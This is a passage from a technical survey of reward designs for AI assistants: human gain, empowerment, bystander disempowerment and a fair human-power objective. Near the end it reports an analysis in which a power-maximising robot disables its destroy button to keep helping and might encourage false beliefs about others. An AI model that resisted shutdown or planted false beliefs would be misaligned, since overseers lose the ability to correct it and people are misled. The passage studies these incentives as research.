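Users who rate a conversation when it ends haven't yet seen the consequences of the reply. Jo and colleagues propose to measure false satisfaction as the drop in a user's satisfaction between the end of the conversation and some later time. Someone who rates a breakup message 5 when it is written and 2 a week later has a false satisfaction of 3. Developers rarely have such later ratings. Even if they did, Alice would score 0, because her assistant changed her wishes along with her diet. Later regret is a strong sign that something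 went wrong, but the absence of regret is much weaker evidence that all was well.

### Rewards over a whole conversation

Some developers try to look beyond the next reply. *CollabLLM* (2025) trains a language model with a multiturn-aware reward, which scores a reply by where the conversation is likely to go next:

reward of a reply = average of R*(whole conversation; g)

where g is the user's goal and R* scores a complete conversation. To calculate the average, the training program simulates several ways the conversation might continue after the reply. Suppose an immediate essay usually leads to a conversation worth 6 points, because the user has to correct it, while a question about the intended reader leads to one worth 8. The model learns to ask, although the question alone produces no text.

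R* takes the whole conversation as input, including who wrote the outline and who chose the argument, so it could in principle reward a user's own contribution. But if the designer makes R* depend only on how good the essay is and how few turns it took, the model gets no reward for leaving some of the writing to the user.

The goal g is also fixed throughout the simulation. Jo and colleagues find that other methods that train on entire conversations also assume the user's intent, though possibly incomplete, already exists and can be discovered. A simulated user with a fixed goal can't work out a better argument while writing, or lose interest in writing because the model does it so well. Training with such users teaches the model when to ask for missing information, but gives it no practice with people whose goals are still forming.

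Jo and colleagues tried *CollabLLM* on realistic requests for writing, learning and advice. It often produced complete, polished work before the user had dealt with the main decisions. Another method, STaR-GATE, which trains models to ask clarifying questions, tended to ask generic ones that delayed useful help. These were a few unscored examples, so they don't show how common either problem is, but they make it doubtful that planning over more turns is enough to protect the user's part in the work. Carroll and colleagues' analysis raises the further concern that an agent that plans this way has more time to benefit from changing what the user wants.

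## Rewarding the improvement over what the person already achieves

If an assistant's reward depends on the finished essay or on the user's rating, the assistant also gets credit for what the user would have managed alone. It scores high with a strong writer even if its suggestions made no difference. A designer can instead reward human gain, which is how much better the person does at their own goals than they would with a reference agent. Researchers at Tencent, which publishes the mobile game *Honor of Kings*, proposed this idea.

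### Credit for what the person did alone

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* that strong game agents tend to dominate play and give their human teammates a poor experience. Their example has a coin and an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push the obstacle towards the person and walk through to take the coin, or it can pull the obstacle back so that the person can take the coin. The team gets the coin either way, but the person does nothing if the agent takes it.

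The obvious remedy is to add the person's own reward to the agent's:

total = task return + α × person's return

where α is a weight. This creates a problem of credit assignment, which means working out whose actions produced a result. If the person does well without help, the agent's total rises whatever it was doing at the time, and it may learn to repeat actions that had no effect.

### Training in two stages

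Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG) subtracts what the person would probably have achieved anyway:

1. The researchers freeze the original agent and let it play with a human model. A neural network learns to predict the person's return from each state.
2. They freeze this network and train the agent further, comparing the person's return after each action with the prediction.

The gain of action a in state s is

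Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V₀ᴴ(s)

Gᴴ is the discounted total of the person's rewards from that moment on, and E is its average while the person plays with the agent being trained. V₀ᴴ(s) is the discounted total the person could expect from the same state with the original agent.

A second network estimates Δ̂(s), the average of the positive gains in that state. Training then makes an action more or less likely according to

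A(s, a) + α(Δ(s, a) − Δ̂(s))

where A(s, a) is how much better the action is for the agent's original task than its average from that state. The researchers set α to 2. Half of the training games included the human model and half had only agents, so that the agent would keep its ability to win.

The two stages took 12 and 40 hours on 288 graphics processors, so nobody is likely to repeat them for each player. The person's reward was also the same for every player. It included 1 point for defeating an opponent or assisting in a defeat, −1 for dying and 2 for a highlight, which means defeating two or more opponents in quick succession.

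### Tests with 30 players

In *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five fight to destroy a crystal in each other's base. The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. Each could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight or add their own. A high score for most valuable player (MVP) got the most votes, ahead of winning. The other goals in the top five were taking part in team fights, creating highlights and collecting resources. The researchers based the person's reward on the four personal goals, leaving out winning.

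They first compared three agents in 10,000 simulated games each: Wukong, the original agent trained to win; an agent trained with the person's reward added directly; and the RLHG agent. The last two improved the human model's results on all four goals, and RLHG did best on most of them. But the agent with the directly added reward won far fewer games because it followed the human model around throughout the game. RLHG's win rate fell only slightly. Raising α improved the human model's results further but lowered the win rate, and a very large α also lowered the MVP score.

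The researchers then had 30 people play with RLHG and Wukong. Half ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates and did not know which type they had.

| Players | Teammates | Games won | MVP score | Highlights | Participation rate | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Wukong | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.3 |
| Top 1% | RLHG | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 6.28 |
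| Top 30% | Wukong | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 4.98 |
| Top 30% | RLHG | 30% | 9.1 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 5.8 |

With RLHG, the weaker players did better on all four goals than the stronger players did with Wukong. The drop in wins is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 150 games per row, which would make the differences only eight and six games, and chance could easily produce differences that small. But the simulations also showed a small drop, so RLHG probably wins a little less often.

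Players still preferred RLHG to Wukong. On a scale of 1 to 5, the stronger players rated their gaming experience at 4.22 with RLHG and 3.06 with Wukong, and the weaker players rated theirs at 4.01 and 2.40. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) also found that results are a limited guide to what people like in a teammate. In an experiment with 241 people, using the cooperative card game Hanabi, the team's final score predicted preferences less well than some properties of the agent did, such as how varied its actions were.

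The ratings are good evidence that these players enjoyed playing with RLHG more than with Wukong. They may overstate the difference somewhat, because players were told in the instructions that their teammates would help with personal goals, and Wukong had not been trained to do that.

In one recorded scene, a player goes after a monster that gives a bonus. Wukong competes for the monster and takes it, while RLHG leaves it to the player. RLHG learned to do this from a reward that counts the bonus only if the player gets it. The same reward could encourage token participation, since an agent might do most of the fighting and leave the player the final blow. In the kitchen, a robot could loosen the lid, let the person give it the last quarter turn, and count the step as the person's.

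The reward does not depend on which of the four goals a particular player cares about. Gao and colleagues do describe one setting that designers could adjust to suit the player, a threshold for the agent's estimated prospects of winning. The agent pursues the player's goals only while its estimate is above that threshold. They tested this setting only in simulation.

### Gains in the coffee task

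With the idle helper as the reference agent, the baseline in the coffee task is −0.8 points. If the person's reward counts only the finished coffee and the minutes taken, takeover returns 7 and bottleneck help 5, so their gains are

takeover: 7 − (−0.8) = 7.8

bottleneck help: 5 − (−0.8) = 5.8

Takeover still ranks first. Now suppose that each step the person does is worth 2 points to them. The idle helper then returns 0.4, because the person completes 0.6 steps on average, and the gains become

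takeover: 7 − 0.4 = 6.6

bottleneck help: 9 − 0.4 = 8.6

The ranking reverses because the person's reward has changed. Subtracting the baseline lowers both options by the same amount, so it can't change which one is better. In RLHG, the agent's restraint with the monster likewise depends on a reward for what the player does personally.

*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) uses the same subtraction for a quite different purpose on an online platform. It rewards a recommender for the improvement over a standard selection of items. The designers measure this improvement in short-term engagement, expected retention and revenue, weighted according to business requirements, so a user spending more than they wanted to would count as a gain.

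### What subtracting a baseline does during training

Training by trial and error shifts the probabilities of actions, and those probabilities always add up to 1. If takeover becomes 0.01 more likely, bottleneck help has to become 0.01 less likely. With the outcome-only reward, this raises the expected return by 0.01 × (7 − 5) = 0.02, and the expected gain by 0.01 × (7.8 − 5.8), which is also 0.02. In general, the average update is proportional to

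Σ (change in probability of a) × (return of a − b(s))

where the sum runs over all actions and b(s) is any quantity that depends only on the state. The changes in probability sum to zero, so b(s) drops out.

RLHG subtracts two quantities, V₀ᴴ and Δ̂, which can depend on the state and the person's earlier behaviour but not on the agent's next action. RLHG should therefore push the agent, on average over all possible games, in the same direction as adding the person's reward directly. Yet the RLHG agent learned to help while still winning, whereas the agent trained with the person's reward added directly learned to follow people around.

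Noise may be part of the explanation. A player's return varies a lot with their own play, and subtracting a good prediction of that return makes the agent's contribution easier to detect in a limited number of games. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes the same argument for two language models, one that thinks about a problem and one that solves it. The thinker's credit is the joint result minus what the solver achieves without the thinker's output. Subtracting the solver's result leaves the average update unchanged and can make the updates less noisy.

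Laidlaw and colleagues reduced noise in AssistanceZero's search by splitting the predicted reward into a part from the person's action and a part from the assistant's. The search evaluates the person's part after using their action to update its belief about their goal. It evaluates the assistant's part with the belief from before that update, so randomly sampled human actions no longer add noise to it. The split doesn't change the expected total reward.

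The level of the baseline can also matter. Suppose the agent has three equally likely actions that lead to 8, 12 and 16 points for the person, who could have expected 10 with the original agent. The average is 12, so adding the person's reward directly gives the actions weights of −4, 0 and +4. RLHG computes gains of −2, 2 and 6, then subtracts 4, the average of the positive gains. The resulting weights are −6, −2 and +2, each 2 points lower than before. The second action becomes less likely even though it leaves the person better off than the original agent would.

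Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that such a shift can change what an agent learns. They trained agents to choose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, using pairs of baselines that gave equally noisy updates. With the lower baseline, agents tended to repeat their last choice, and some settled permanently on the second-best option. With the higher one, they kept trying alternatives, and all 15 runs found the best option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) links the benefit of a baseline to less aggressive updates and suggests that this may matter more than reducing noise.

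RLHG's higher baseline may therefore have kept the agent from settling early on a habit such as following the player. It may also have helped that RLHG started its second stage with a fully trained prediction of the person's return, whereas the other agent had to keep updating its prediction as its policy changed. While such a prediction is too low, almost any action seems to deserve credit. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them. A useful test would be to give both agents equally good predictions and raise the other agent's baseline by a constant. If it then did as well as RLHG, the comparison with the original agent would have no special importance.

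The tests with people can't settle this either, because they included only RLHG and Wukong. Unlike Wukong, RLHG had a reward for the player's goals, was trained with a human model, and took the player's recent behaviour as an input. Any of these could have made players happier even without the subtraction.

Discarding all actions with a negative gain would change the average update. An early version of the paper mentions such a filter for the agent's policy, although the detailed algorithm in that version doesn't apply it to the policy. In the published version, Gao and colleagues use the filter only to train the network that estimates Δ̂. This is better, because filtering the policy's updates would favor risky actions. An action that gains the person 6 points half of the time and loses them 10 the other half is worth −2 on average. If the losses were counted as zero, it would seem to be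 worth 3, more than a safe action that always gains 2.

### Later uses of gain

Researchers have since applied the idea mostly to models that help other models. *Correct Is Not Enough* trains a planner whose plans a second model carries out, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) bases part of the planner's reward on the improvement u in the second model's results. If m is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning, this part is

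0.5 × (1 + m) × u

A plan with a quality score of 0 still earns half credit for its usefulness. With the simpler product m × u, it would earn nothing, even if the score was a mistake. A designer combining human gain with a rating of how gently a robot helps would face the same choice.

Tests with people remain harder to arrange. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) observes that researchers usually study either performance or people's preferences, partly because human behaviour is hard to model. *CollabBench* (2026) evaluates agents on both efficiency and emotional fit in cooperative games with simulated players. Its agents learned to balance the two, but the results don't show whether real players would feel better.

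### Which baseline to choose

The baseline doesn't affect which action is best, but it affects whether an agent appears to help. The table gives the gains in the coffee task for three reference agents: the idle helper, an older robot that takes over, and a human helper who opens the jar as fast as the robot and then leaves.

| Baseline | Takeover, outcomes only | Bottleneck help, outcomes only | Takeover, 2 points per own step | Bottleneck help, 2 points per own step |
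|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 7.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Older robot that takes over | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Human helper | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Comparing the assisted result with what the person achieves alone is the natural way to find out whether someone needs help, and it also helps a robot decide whom to help first. If a neighbour would score 9 alone and 10 with help, the robot should first help the person with the weak grip, who gains 5.8 from bottleneck help, even though the neighbour would end up with the higher score. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes a similar point about teams of language models. Valuing an agent by deleting its message shifts all the credits at one decision by the same amount, but the shift varies between decisions, so it matters when comparing decisions.

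Nobody plays *Honor of Kings* alone against five opponents. Gao and colleagues define the person's "primitive performance" as that of a human model with four Wukong agents as teammates. The human model plays at the level of the top 1%, so the baseline is probably too high for most players.

An older agent can also be a very weak baseline. If it gets in the way so much that the person scores −5, a new agent that raises the score to −2 shows a gain of 3, even though the person would have scored −0.8 with no agent at all.

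If a care worker visits someone every morning, a robot might replace those visits, so a human helper is the more relevant comparison. The players' rating scale included such a comparison, with 3 defined as close to playing with human teammates. Both groups rated RLHG above 3, but they had to remember what playing with humans was like, since all their teammates in the test were agents. The Minecraft experiment with AssistanceZero made the comparison directly by having participants also build with an expert human player.

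A helper can also produce a large gain and still do worse than it could have. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* instead uses regret, which compares a pair's results with the best they could have achieved. If the person's own steps are worth 2 points each, takeover scores 6.6 points more than the idle helper but 2 points less than bottleneck help.

The person's own ability can change too. If their hand heals and they always manage the jar, they score 4 alone, and the first week's baseline of −0.8 overstates the robot's contribution. Measuring the baseline again each month would fix this, but a robot rewarded for each morning's gain would then benefit if the person's ability declined. If months of takeover leave the person unable to open the jar, their score alone falls to −2. With the outcome-only reward, the gain from takeover then rises from 7.8 to 9, although the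 person is no better off. The gain rises because the robot's earlier actions have lowered the baseline that the designer subtracts.

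## Rewarding the person's influence over what happens

To reward an agent for human gain, a designer has to know which goals matter to the person. Gao and colleagues could ask their players, but people at home will want things from a robot that nobody listed in advance. Some researchers therefore leave the person's goals out of the reward. They train the agent to increase the person's influence over what happens next, however the person uses it. They call this influence empowerment and measure it in bits.

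### Counting influence in bits

A drinks machine has four buttons, for coffee, tea, cocoa and soup. An observer who thinks all four drinks are equally likely could find out which one is coming with two yes-or-no questions, so the observer's uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Seeing which button a person presses removes this uncertainty, so the press carries 2 bits of information about the drink. If a robot has already made coffee and the buttons no longer do anything, the press carries 0 bits.

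The general quantity is mutual information:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the person's action and S is a later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the machine delivers the right drink 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, about 1.36 bits of uncertainty remain after the press, and the mutual information between the press and the drink is about 0.64 bits.

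Mutual information also depends on what the person tends to do. Someone who always presses the coffee button gives an observer no news, so I is 0 even when all four buttons work. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced empowerment in 2005, avoided this by taking the highest value that any way of choosing actions could give:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

With four working buttons, this is 2 bits for everyone, including the person who only drinks coffee.

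In the coffee task, A can be the number of steps the person sets out to do, and S can be the final state. The designer must also decide which final states to treat as different.

| Helper | Bits if only "coffee" or "no coffee" counts | Bits if every end state counts |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Bottleneck help | 1 | 1.58 |
| Takeover | 0 | 0 |

With takeover, coffee gets made whatever the person does, whereas with bottleneck help the person decides whether it gets made. On the finer description, they decide whether to stop at an open jar, a full machine or a finished cup. Bottleneck help therefore scores highest on empowerment, with no bonus for the person's own steps or estimate of what they want.

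The idle helper's 1.17 bits are less reassuring, because a person who never managed to open the jar would still score 1 bit. Trying and failing leads to a different state from not trying, and empowerment counts every effect a person can have, including the ones they would rather avoid.

### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to train assistants. They describe a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them. They note that the boundary between assisting with a task and solving it in the person's place isn't clearly defined, and that either response may suit the situation. Their reward favours clearing the path:

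R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment)

R_original covers requirements that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight.

They first tried this on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person who wants to reach a goal square. The robot can move the blocks but can't see the goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulates 1,000 sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of different end states. They compared this robot with robots that infer the goal from the person's moves. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

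| Robot | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

When the robot had a short and correct list of possible goals, inferring the person's goal was as reliable as using empowerment, and quicker. With a wrong or very long list, the goal-inferring robot sometimes moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and the two were stuck. The empowerment robot didn't use a list, so it avoided errors from a bad one, but the person took a longer route.

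Twenty people then steered a simulated lunar lander together with a software copilot. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for this, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions instead. The copilot also earned a reward for landing at the right site, although it couldn't see where that was. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the empowerment term and 17% when it didn't. With the term, the copilot learned to slow and steady the lander, which made it easier to steer.

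This is good evidence that the extra stability helped, and weaker evidence that players felt more in control. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their control at 4.7 with the term and 3.6 without it, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The reward discouraged landing, probably because a lander can go to many places from the air but not from the ground.

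### Influence under the person's actual behaviour

Random continuations are a crude guide to influence, since they include many things the person would never do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure what they call effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policies that the person and the robot actually follow:

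E = average of [ I(a₁ᴴ; s⁺) + γ I(a₂ᴴ; s⁺) + γ² I(a₃ᴴ; s⁺) + … ]

Here a₁ᴴ, a₂ᴴ and so on are the person's successive actions, and s⁺ is the state at some random later moment, which tends to be further off when γ is closer to 1. The robot learns by repeating these steps:

1. It acts alongside the person and records what happens.
2. A neural network learns to tell the state that really followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. This is called contrastive learning. One version of the network sees the person's action and another doesn't.
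3. The robot's reward is the difference between the two versions' scores for the later state. It approximates the logarithm of P(s⁺ | state, person's action) / P(s⁺ | state).

If coffee follows 25% of all button presses but always follows a press of the coffee button, then pressing that button and getting coffee earns log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits.

In the cooking game Overcooked, a human model trained by imitation prepared dishes while the assistant moved ingredients. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 when the assistant was trained with this reward, 69.3 when it acted at random and 5.1 when it was trained with AvE. In the two other kitchens, the pair scored 72.0 and 8.4 with this reward, compared with 59.4 and 6.0 with the random assistant. The random assistant's scores suggest that the human model did most of the useful work. In one scene, the trained assistant waited for the human model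 to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. A robot rewarded only for finished soup would probably have added the onion to the fuller pot. The researchers didn't test the method with real people.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between influence and reward. If J is the reward that the person earns on average over all the goals they might have, then

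J ≥ (e / β) × √E

where e is about 2.72 and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. The proof needs four conditions:

- the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states;
- the person and robot can eventually get from any starting point to any state;
- the person chooses better actions more often, to the degree that β describes;
- the measure looks far enough ahead, with γ close to 1.

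Under these conditions, raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on how well the person does on average across possible goals, but not on how well they do at any particular goal. A robot that opens 99 doors and blocks one may raise the average and still fail a person who needs the blocked door. The assumption that goals are evenly spread is also hard to accept for a home, because nobody cares about most of the possible arrangements of cups in a kitchen.

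### Completing code only while it is predictable

A coding assistant often suggests a large block of code that the programmer accepts and then has to repair, because part of it rested on a wrong guess. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. Their method, Empower, prepares the training examples as follows:

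1. It takes a program from a collection and cuts it off at a random point.
2. A language model estimates how probable the rest of the real program was, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It sees only the code before each token, without the problem that the program should solve.
3. The method finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold that the researchers choose.
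4. The assistant learns to write exactly this continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. Their combined probability falls from 0.95 to about 0.86 and then to 0.51. With η = 0.32 the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write two tokens and stop. With η = 4 the limit is about 0.06, so it would keep writing.

Empowerment is linked to predictability because a programmer's next token can't carry more information about the future than the uncertainty in the token itself. Programmers therefore give up little influence when they leave predictable text to an assistant. But unpredictable text doesn't always matter either. A variable's name can be hard to predict and make little difference, yet the assistant stops there just as it would at a real design decision.

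Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on solutions to 4,138 competition problems. The same language model wrote these solutions and simulated the programmer, which may have made the programmer unusually easy to predict. With η = 0.32, the programmer solved more of 554 new problems with Empower than with any of the alternatives, including assistants trained to stop after 10 or 20 tokens. Empower also did best when a different language model simulated the programmer.

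One of their measures, the discounted pass rate, gives 0 for an incorrect program and otherwise

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

where the tokens are those that the programmer has to read or write. A correct program of 200 tokens scores about 0.98 if the programmer only reads and accepts it, but about 0.90 if they write it themselves. Like the count of human actions in the tests of AssistanceZero, this measure treats the person's effort as a cost. The researchers used it to evaluate assistants and not to train them, so Empower itself has no incentive to write as much as possible.

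In one study, 18 people each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same language model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per user | about 208 | about 333 |
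| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of 18 people (78%) said they would enjoy Empower more in practice, a statistically significant preference (one-sided p = 0.015, two-sided p about 0.03). Only 61% found its suggestions more relevant, which wasn't a significant difference.

People therefore seem to have liked Empower better, but the reason is unclear. They accepted fewer of its suggestions, about 17 compared with 21 for the other assistant. If the suggestions they accepted were of about average length, they also deleted a larger share of Empower's text, 22% compared with 16%. They may have preferred fewer and shorter suggestions, regardless of where those suggestions stopped. A comparison with an equally brief assistant that stopped at arbitrary points would help to settle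 this, but the researchers made such comparisons only in simulation.

The threshold also rose from 0.32 in simulation to 4 in the human study, where the researchers chose it after a pilot. At 4, the assistant learns to continue a suggestion until the probability of the whole suggestion has fallen to about 6%, so the version that people liked suggested much more than what was nearly certain.

### Options that serve no goal

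Extra options don't help someone who wants one thing. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a robot that maximises empowerment can treat such a person badly. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either make the goals reachable or turn on a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal.

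With the board on, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each of the three steps. That gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals reachable, they can reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or none. That gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. The robot therefore turns on the board, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

Effective empowerment avoids this problem. A person who wants one of the four goals would ignore the switches, so their actions would carry 0 bits with the board on. If the goals are reachable and equally likely, and the person goes straight to the one they want, their actions would carry 2 bits.

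But effective empowerment also has flaws. If someone rewires the drinks machine so that every button delivers the wrong drink, and people keep pressing the button for the drink they want, each press still determines the outcome and carries 2 bits, though nobody gets what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure can guarantee success if it ignores which outcome belongs to which goal. And if a robot serves one person who always presses the coffee button, effective empowerment is 0 whatever the robot does, so the robot has no incentive to keep that button working.

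Pursuing a goal can also mean giving up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family deciding to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of where to go on holiday. The family wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them for that reason. Du and colleagues accept that empowerment isn't the best reward when the agent can infer the person's goal accurately, and they propose combining empowerment with goal inference. An agent could keep options open until it is fairly sure of the goal, then help with it. This would have prevented the deadlock on the grid, because a robot that gave more weight to the person's freedom of movement would have lifted the block off the goal. The agent would still need a rule for how sure it must be before helping with a goal.

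### Routine work that a person enjoys

Empower leaves the unpredictable parts of a task to the person, on the assumption that these are the parts that matter to them. In the coffee task, the person always fills the machine once the jar is open, so an agent that takes over predictable steps would fill it, even for someone who looks forward to doing so every morning. Someone who loves a routine is among the easiest to predict, so the agent would be most confident about taking over the work they would miss.

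Ellis and colleagues can reply that a suggestion takes nothing away from the programmer, who can ignore it and type. That is a fair defence of an assistant that only makes suggestions, but it doesn't cover an extension they propose, in which the assistant automatically takes actions it predicts the person would take. If a robot has already filled the coffee machine, for example, the person can no longer decline the help.

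The older form of empowerment doesn't protect the person's work either. A robot that makes any of four drinks at the press of a button gives the person 2 bits of empowerment, even though pressing the button is all they do. Bottleneck help with coffee gives them at most 1.58 bits. Empowerment rewards leaving decisions to the person, so it protects their work only when they make those decisions by doing the work.

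### Influence at a bystander's expense

An assistant can also increase one person's influence by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that colleagues find it harder to arrange their own work. They define bystander disempowerment as

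D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with a discount. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. As with human gain, the result depends on the reference, which in their experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

Their theorem concerns actions that increase the user's influence and reduce the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant would, and the bystander's losses from them outweigh any gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander ends up with less influence. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it shows that an assistant can reduce the bystander's influence without intending harm or even representing the bystander's interests.

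The researchers tested this on 400 random layouts of a 5 × 5 grid. A user and a bystander each walked to their own goal, and boxes could block their way. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, while another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
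|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rate ranged from 27% to 96%, and for the two more capable assistants it depended strongly on the reward. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them did nothing for the user. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user, perhaps because the bystander's movements disturbed its predictions. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moves at random, which may have removed the incentive to freeze them.

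These percentages show that the effect is common in small, crowded grids, but they don't measure how large it is, because a reduction of any size counts. The random reference assistant presumably also froze bystanders sometimes, which would make the trained one look better by comparison. All the people were simulated, and none adapted to being blocked.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's influence in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do, and someone would have to decide how much each person's influence counts.

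### Losing control to an agent that does as people wish

The goal-inferring assistant on the grid tried to do what its user wanted, yet it disempowered bystanders at least as often as the other assistant in every condition. This supports a broader argument that agents can follow people's intentions and still erode human agency. Such an agent checks each action against what someone wants now, but actions that are unobjectionable individually can add up to a loss of human control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that this control can erode "through many individually unremarkable transfers".

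The same can happen to the user. Someone might ask a robot to make the coffee, then to choose the beans, and later to do all the shopping. The robot carries out every request, and after a year its defaults determine most of what is in the kitchen. If the person never formed a wish about how much to leave to the robot, the robot did not violate any intention of theirs.

One answer is that a person who cares about staying in control also intends to stay in control, so an agent that truly follows their intentions would protect that. This works for people who notice they are losing control and say so. It works less well when the loss is gradual, or when it falls on colleagues whose intentions the agent doesn't serve. An agent could also go too far in preserving someone's influence. If it refused to do shopping that they gladly hand over, it would override a decision that is theirs to make.

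### Maximising human power directly

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a reward that addresses both the irrelevant switches and the bystanders. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C(g), the discounted probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ [ C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + C(g₃)^ζ + … ]

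where ζ is above 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. The researchers suggest ζ = 2. Four drinks that the person can get for certain give 2 bits, as before. Switches that serve no goal add nothing, and the rewired machine no longer scores well, because nobody who wants coffee gets it.

C(g) also allows for human error, which limits how many options the robot should offer. Suppose a person picks the option they want about 7.4 times as often as each of the others. On a very long menu they would usually pick something else, and with ζ = 2 their power is highest with about six options. An agent that maximises the older form of empowerment would offer as many as possible. For similar reasons, the robot sometimes asks for confirmation, as in one example where people make mistakes 10% of the time and it asks once before obeying.

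To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ [ 2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … ]

where I₁ and I₂ are the power of each person and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, while 4 bits for one and none for the other give about −0.09. If two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. A robot with this reward would have a strong reason not to trap a bystander in a corner.

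The measure still doesn't protect a person's wish to do the work themselves. A robot that makes all the coffee on request gives the person more power than one that leaves them two steps, because leaving them steps takes longer and C(g) is discounted. A designer could add "coffee that I made myself" to the possible goals, but as in an assistance game, this protects only the wishes that the designer thought to list.

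Heitzig and Potham acknowledge some less welcome incentives. In their analysis, a robot with a pause button and a destroy button usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. The robot might also encourage false beliefs about how other people will behave, if these made everyone better able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That defence relies on their measure of power being right, and they expect it to miss some aspects of power. This is one reason they want the robot to maximise the measure only softly, with some randomness in its choices.

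So far, support for this proposal comes from proofs, toy examples, and a gridworld learning experiment in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Both papers call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach and for tests with real people.

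## Rewarding what the person can later do without help

A robot that opens the coffee jar whenever asked gives a person with a weak grip full control over making coffee today. But if their hand could have recovered with practice, the robot may also be why they still can't open a jar next year. Most rewards for assistive agents can't capture this effect because they cover only a single task or interaction, such as making a cup of coffee, playing a match or having a conversation.

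### How far ahead the reward looks

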